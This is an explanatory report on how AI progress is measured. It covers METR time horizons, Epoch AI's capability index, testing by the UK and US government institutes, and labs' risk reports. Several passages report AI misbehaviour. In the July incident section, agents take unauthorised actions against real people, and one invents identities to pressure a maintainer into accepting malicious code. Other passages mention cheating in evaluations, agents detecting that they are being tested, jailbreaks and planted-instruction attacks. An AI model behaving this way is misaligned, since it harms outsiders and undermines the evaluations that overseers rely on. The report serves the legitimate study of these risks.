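Any error in measuring how long people take on the tasks carries over into the horizon. In METR's original study, people made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a few seconds and succeeded in 286. Only the successful attempts count towards a task's length, so if someone works for six hours and gives up, their time is left out of the average even though it is evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

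The other known error is larger and works in the opposite direction. METR's testers are new to each project, which makes them slower. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few repairs from METR's own software, the contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio holds for the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours corresponds to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. METR recommends thinking of its hours as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

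The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, an error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

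It is also unclear whether task length measures difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how length and difficulty are related. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Something similar could happen among tasks longer than 30 hours, but nobody has the data to check.

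Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it passed, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published trend, and closer to it than Nguyen and Fithian's improved time horizons were. METR's chart may be a better record of how able the models are than of how many hours of work they can do.

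### Tidy tasks and real work

METR rejects the inference from its time horizon that AI will soon replace office workers, though charts of the time horizon circulate widely, often with that suggestion. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects to this use of the charts. Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that no program can score.

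Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the work is going on. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half. This suggests that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, but the evidence is fairly thin because even the messiest tasks were much tidier than an ordinary research project. METR later found that models' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

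Outside software, the time a task takes people can be only weakly related to whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the correlation was low for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, a time horizon may not mean much.

The time horizon is a good measure of progress at checkable technical work, though its trend is more trustworthy than its level. It is useful to people worried about takeoff because much of AI research is this kind of work, but employers can't use it to determine which jobs a model could take over.

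### How Epoch AI combines many tests

Epoch AI's index combines results from 41 benchmarks, many of which other people built and ran, and doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. Comparing models of different generations is difficult because they have rarely taken the same tests. Old models score close to zero on hard new benchmarks, and nobody bothers to run new models on easy old ones.

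The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, s, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 73%. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores it has.

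The scale depends on overlap in the tests that different models have taken. Suppose older models have taken tests A and B, and newer models have taken B and C. Epoch AI can use the scores on B to measure the gap between the two groups, and then work out how much harder C is than A, even if no model has taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations, including any caused by AI automating AI research. Anthropic's AECI extends the idea to internal models.

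Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. These values are arbitrary, and Epoch AI could have chosen 0 and 1. Calling a model at 150 "15% better" than one at 130 is therefore meaningless, but differences between scores can be compared. If the best models gain ten points in a year, they have advanced by half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about fourteen months apart. If they gain twenty points the next year, progress on this scale has doubled, and it would still have doubled with different anchors.

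The measured rate of progress might not have doubled with different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both subjects, and a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had too little early data to rule it out. An index made mostly of programming and mathematics would show faster progress than one made mostly of other subjects.

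A single number also hides differences between models' strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both, and it tries measuring four separate skills instead. Epoch AI has also found more than one dimension in models' scores. A single scale is still reasonable for tracking the frontier over time, because the leading models have tended to improve on most benchmarks together, but it is less useful for choosing between two similar models for a particular job.

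The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November, which measure how well its models predict text, broke sharply from their earlier trend. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, showed such a break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model could then become much better at predicting text without an equal gain on tests that let it reason at length. This hypothesis is untested, and METR reviewed the research note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

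Some people convert ECI scores into time horizons because the ECI can still measure models that are too capable for METR's older tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares one such conversion with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from whose hours were counted. If the labs used the hours of their own experienced staff, METR's finding that contractors take five to eighteen times as long would explain much of it, and messier work at the labs could explain more. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the conversion, but it doesn't refute the horizons METR measured on its own tasks.

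In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models more directly, on real tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Does any scale have equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike thermometers, don't have equal units, so nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Benchmarks rank models but don't show how far apart they are. In some kinds of work, such as scientific discovery, going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would transform the world, and *General capability* treats later gains in the success rate as a bonus. In other kinds of work, the last few percentage points of the success rate matter most.

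Although hours are equal units, equal increases in the time horizon needn't reflect equal increases in capability, because hours measure the length of the tasks. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows this. Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the axis. If the horizon doubles every few months, the same data curve steeply upwards on a chart in hours but form a straight line on a chart of the number of doublings.

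Lewis is right about this, and the ECI has the same problem. Its units are equal only if one accepts the curve Epoch AI chose to link capability to scores. Stretching the scale at one end can make an acceleration disappear without changing the order of the models.

Most decisions, however, don't require equal units of capability. A government that wants to know when models will be able to do week-long software projects can extend the trend in task length, measured in hours, and later check the forecast. The forecast may be wrong, but it has a definite meaning. A sudden departure from a measure's past trend is also informative, particularly if it appears on several measures built in different ways, because a quirk in one scale is unlikely to show up in all of them at once. Claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year" should be given up, because they do require equal units.

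### Reading a new score

A new model's score usually reaches the public as a single number, so it helps to find the interval first. METR's January revision gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The order of the two models is more certain than this overlap suggests, because the intervals account for the chance that a different set of tasks would have been easier or harder, and a harder set would lower both models' scores. The intervals are more useful for judging the uncertainty in each horizon than for ranking models tested on the same tasks.

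The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old system and the new one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of that was chance, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly better with the old software. A low score may mean the testers chose a poor scaffold or cut the model off too early. Undetected reward hacking can make a score too high. Scores from different testers are hard to compare unless each tester describes the tools and the amount of output it allowed.

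METR plots each model by its release date, but the lab finished training it earlier. If labs begin to hold models back for longer, the public trend can change even if the pace of research doesn't. METR also takes time to publish its estimates. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, about a month after Anthropic announced the model, and a copy of its page from August still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A chart with no new points above the old ones may only mean that METR hasn't finished testing.

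## What government institutes test and publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly test models before release, often in versions that no customer can buy, whereas METR and Epoch AI mostly measure models that anyone can use. Both government institutes need the labs' consent for this testing, and they share many of their results only with officials and the labs.

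### What the institutes can ask for

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began testing frontier models in November 2023. It is a research body with no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the labs' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

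The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, and Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute for 2024. Both institutes have since taken on more work. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has continued to attract strong candidates, although it pays less than private companies.

CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. (Its newer name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Its access also comes from agreements with labs. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*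 (2026) described them as ongoing, on updated terms. AISI has partnerships with all of these companies except, as far as its announcements show, xAI.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Labs often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. AISI can also switch off the filters that labs use to block dangerous cyber work.

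It is less clear whether the institutes see a model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. NIST's announcement did not mention traces or information about how a lab does its research. AISI must see at least part of some models' reasoning, since it has reported what an agent considered doing as well as what it did.

### Refusal and delay

A lab can refuse to submit a model for testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

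Another government can also interfere with an institute's access to models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Its reason, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), was "Because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

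The interruption lasted 17 days. AISI may have only a week or two with a model before its release, so a delay this long could remove the chance to test it beforehand. AISI's position had also looked uncertain in June, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so either the order did not cut off its access or AISI regained access within about six weeks.

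In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 3 December, Chris Elmore told MPs in a written answer for the Foreign Office that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

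His answer describes a general practice and does not guarantee that AISI tests every leading model, as Mythos 5.1 shows. He did not say how early the tests begin or how thorough they are. The question was partly about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, the kind of model outsiders know least about. Elmore said that AISI had a strong relationship with Anthropic, but he did not say whether it had tested that model.

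### From a lab's offer to a published result

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of fast government testing. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, but gave AISI access. According to the think tank CEPA, no other tester outside the United States had access.

AISI measures AI agents' hacking ability with two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent must find protected data by exploiting a weakness in a system. In a cyber range, it must carry out a longer, multi-step attack on a simulated network, often using what it finds at one step to attempt the next. AISI runs the agents in isolated virtual machines on its own research platform. It repeats each challenge because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Staff then review the records of what the agent did, and AISI also analyzes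 them with software.

The AI Security Institute published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the model continued the earlier trend on capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better than its predecessors on multi-step simulations. CEPA describes the result as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The tests are good evidence that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that it could break into a particular power station or bank, where defenders would be watching and could respond.

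Soon afterwards AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the simulations. Customers could have tested GPT-5.5 themselves after its release. Most people could not use Mythos Preview, so AISI's report on it was one of the few checks on Anthropic's own account of the model.

AISI doesn't always receive the finished model. In 2025, for example, it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. If a lab continues training or changes the safeguards after handing over a snapshot, the results may not apply to the model that customers get.

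### What the published tests have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shared most of its early results with government and the labs, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It remains the fullest public summary of the institute's data, but AI changes a lot in a year.

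The report measured cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, much as METR does for software. The length of task that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models completed about half of the tasks AISI rated as apprentice level, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold in a year. METR's latest doubling time for mostly software tasks, 3.6 months, means growing about tenfold. The two doubling times cover different skills and periods, so they don't contradict each other. In May 2026 AISI reported that the cyber doubling time had shortened and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

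AISI has also found that such trends depend partly on how much computing power the tester lets an agent use on a task. Standard tests limit this amount. When AISI raised the limit, agents solved harder tasks, and the apparent pace of progress changed. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, a test with a low limit will understate how much they have improved. This is a form of the elicitation problem that affects METR's horizons.

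The trends report also covered safeguards, which customers and independent researchers are less able to test. AISI's specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the earlier of two models, and more than seven hours for the other, released six months later. The developers had made real progress, but a skilled team could still defeat the newer safeguards in a working day.

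Government tests are also useful for comparing countries. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models and remove their safeguards. A government that learns of a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

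In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks and published the comparison. The American models did better overall, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker as those built on the American models. The finding is useful to companies choosing a model, but CAISI's duties include assessing foreign competition, so its choice of American models is worth checking. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

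Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries. The institutes' international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good testing practice. Shared methods should make results easier to compare, but so far AISI and CAISI have supplied most of the evidence on the strongest models.

Two of AISI's findings give reason for caution about test results in general. It found cheating, which METR also has to check for, in all of its cyber evaluations. It also ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. If an agent can tell that a government is testing it, good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

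### The July incident

In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found by accident that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

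In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not break out of the isolated environment, since the test included an internet connection.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35. These figures should not be read as failure rates for the two models. The runs were not independent, since most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

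The incident is still important evidence, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions only partly explain the behavior. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't explicitly told them not to, because it had assumed that the models' training made that instruction unnecessary.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI is now adding that monitoring, restricting internet access, and checking older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

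AISI followed up by simulating the problem. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than the company's previous models. This is a good use of a government laboratory because it turned one alarming event into a test that AISI can repeat on each new model.

### What ministers and agencies receive

Officials see more than the public does, particularly in the United States. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST published that total but not the results for the unreleased models. Experts from other agencies take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. When CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, kept the result secret or never ran the test.

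An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary, classified process for judging models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a secret threshold, and the government asks participating labs for access to any model that meets it, for up to 30 days before the lab first releases the model to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps write the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

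The White House's secret rules for reviewing AI models date from August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The following month, a freedom of information request produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the disclosure "very partly" revealed the rules. Governments have good reasons to classify tests of hacking ability, because publishing the tasks would help attackers and let labs train on them. Those reasons apply less well to rules about who reviews a model and when.

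British ministers also receive private results, but AISI publishes more of its general conclusions. On 30 November it posted a page for a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Burnham quoted from the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day. The directors wrote that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this conclusion highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

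### Internal use and the next model

Testing before release can come months after a lab starts using a model. Suppose a lab gives its staff a new model on 1 January and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 June. If the US government gets the full 30 days of access before that release, it first sees the model on 2 May, after four months of internal use. By then, the model may have written much of the code for its successor. If the lab was working at twice its former pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would have made as much progress in those four months as it used to make in eight.

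CAISI's tests of unreleased models narrow this gap by an unknown amount. An unreleased model might be a week from launch or one the lab intends to keep for itself, and the published total of 40 does not separate the two. US Senator Jim Banks warned in a letter published in August that such models may fall outside existing oversight altogether (Senator Banks's office, 2026). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but the institute proposes to help write voluntary standards and is not asking for binding rules.

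AISI has some access to what happens inside labs. One of its teams tries to defeat the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their internal AI agents. These tests are more informative about internal use than another test of a finished model, because a lab's control over its agents depends on those systems. They show how well a lab could catch misbehaviour, but not how much of the lab's research its agents are doing.

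A test measures a model's ability at one moment. If one lab took a year to build a model and another took three months to build an equally capable one, both models would get the same score. Testing successive models shows how fast a lab has been improving, but only up to the latest model it has shared. To estimate when the next one will arrive, officials would need data about research that labs keep to themselves, and the agreements NIST has described do not require labs to share it regularly.

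The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter to Burnham, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. It reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while AI systems write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas. It also warns that faster progress could outpace testing. The directors told Burnham that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They may well be right, but a minister could not check that claim using the results of cyber tests.

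## Reading the labs' own reports

Government tests of finished models reveal little about how fast a lab is working on the next one. Most public evidence about that pace comes from the labs' own documents. Labs write these mainly to argue that their models are safe enough, so information about pace tends to appear in passing, and each lab chooses how much to include.

### What the documents contain

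A safety framework is a lab's standing policy on dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets ability thresholds and describes what the lab will do when a model reaches one. Frameworks contain little data, but they define the terms that the other documents use.

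A system card covers one model and is usually published when that model is released. The most useful parts for judging the pace of AI progress are the results on tests of AI research ability, the comparison with the lab's earlier models, and any remarks on how the lab's staff use the new model. By the time customers read the card, the lab may already be using a better model.

Risk reports can fill some of that gap because they also cover unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also describes how Anthropic reviews a model before giving it to staff and how it monitors internal use. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report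 is 186 pages long and covers February to July.

The August report also disclosed an internal model called "Model 2". It appeared to be stronger than Mythos, Anthropic's top model, and the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Charts of released models would have omitted it, so anyone relying on them would have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

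### Who decides what goes in

Some laws now require labs to publish documents like these, but the labs still decide most of what goes in them. The labs also write the frameworks that the reports apply. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and its rules on redaction and review. The August report lists these changes near the beginning. This is good practice, because a reader comparing two ratings needs to know whether the standard changed.

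Outside review helps, but its terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers never see a review that a lab has vetoed, so the published reviews may be more favorable to the lab than all the reviews written under such terms. METR expected different terms for future reviews.

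Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request an outside review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in a commentary that it had not done so for the August report, and he found it odd that the report left cyberattacks out of its core threats (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Labs sometimes revise documents after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed it six days later. The new text clarified which alignment tests the company had built after training the model, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. These changes substantially affect how a reader should interpret the results, but anyone who read the first version would have to return to the document and see the change log at the top to learn of them.

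### Comparing the labs

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to score AI companies on disclosure. Its December 2025 edition checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a company's leading model, the model itself, and its distribution and use after release. A company earns a point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy.

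| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average across all 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to the researchers changing many of the indicators. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

These scores give a rough idea of a lab's disclosure habits, and xAI's is low enough to be informative, but they are a poor guide to how much a lab reveals about its pace of progress. IBM came first with 95 and is far from the frontier. A company could also score well by describing its data, energy use and customers in detail while saying little about its internal models. The scores are also a year old, and predate both of Anthropic's risk reports and the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

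### Looking for signs of pace

The list of tests in a system card is a good place to start, especially when compared with the list in the previous card. Labs use many of these tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as complete a research project alone. A saturated test no longer supports that claim. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. That loss of confidence is a sign of progress, although it doesn't show how much.

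When a lab drops a test from the new edition of its report without giving a reason, readers lose a series of comparable numbers. If the lab explains that the test was saturated, they also learn that its models have improved.

Results on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, need more caution. METR's *Notes*, a collection of unpolished research updates, describes a November study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. The study found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A better alignment score in a new system card could therefore mean either that the model behaves better or that it recognises the test.

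A lab may also correct an earlier rating. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its rating of one weapons risk. Its previous report had been too optimistic, apparently in good faith, and no outsider could have known that.

#### The February staff survey

When tests saturate, labs rely more on surveying their own staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing an employee survey as part of its evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

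The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were poorly framed and offered answers that were too coarse. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, which matters more in a small survey.

Suppose 20 people answer a survey and none of them thinks a model could replace a junior researcher. Even if about 14% of the whole staff thought it could, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Respondents may also all use the model for similar work, or hesitate to give an answer that would cause trouble for their employer.

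METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's report concentrated on ruling out full automation of research, when AI could greatly speed up research well before that point. A survey on whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this speedup, because ten researchers with good tools may do the work of thirty even if the model can't replace any of them.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

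#### Reading a threshold

A statement that a lab has "not reached" a threshold is only as informative as the threshold's definition. Cotra summarises the test for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the version of Anthropic's RSP that took effect in July 2026. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in compute, is the cause.

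The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on average, and 12 in their best sustained stretch. If they now gain 21, progress is 2.1 times the old average but only 1.75 times the fastest old rate, which is the baseline in Anthropic's definition. The cause of a speedup is more open to judgement, because a lab that adds staff, chips and AI tools at the same time can't easily tell which one sped up progress.

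### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a kind of measurement that labs normally keep to themselves. During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token in a sample of text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

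loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct token at three points in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart shows the loss itself, under the name log-perplexity.

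The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought it more urgent for labs to agree on shared safety measures. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

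In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased OpenAI model from the calculation.

A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. Three years at the old rate would lower the loss by about 0.07, and nine months at the new rate would lower it by about 0.12. The speedup is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so progress should tend to slow.

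#### How much the record can show

The number seven is uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio also depends heavily on the slow period, and OpenAI's may have been unusual.

The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research accumulated and then showed up on the chart within a few months, helped by computing power the company had not yet used.

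If the stalled years only delayed the gains, it is fairer to compare the recent rate with the average over the whole period. Three years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year average about 0.05 a year, so the recent rate would be roughly three times the average, rather than seven times the earlier rate. Some of the recent gains would also be delayed gains from the stalled years, which OpenAI can't repeat.

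Anthropic's data gives some support to the catch-up explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI were speeding up pretraining research by a similar amount at both companies, we would expect the changes in trend to be more similar. However, the companies used different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

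Another limitation is that OpenAI's sample is small, as the company admits, and consists only of code. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A lab that adds more code will probably lower its loss on code without improving as much elsewhere.

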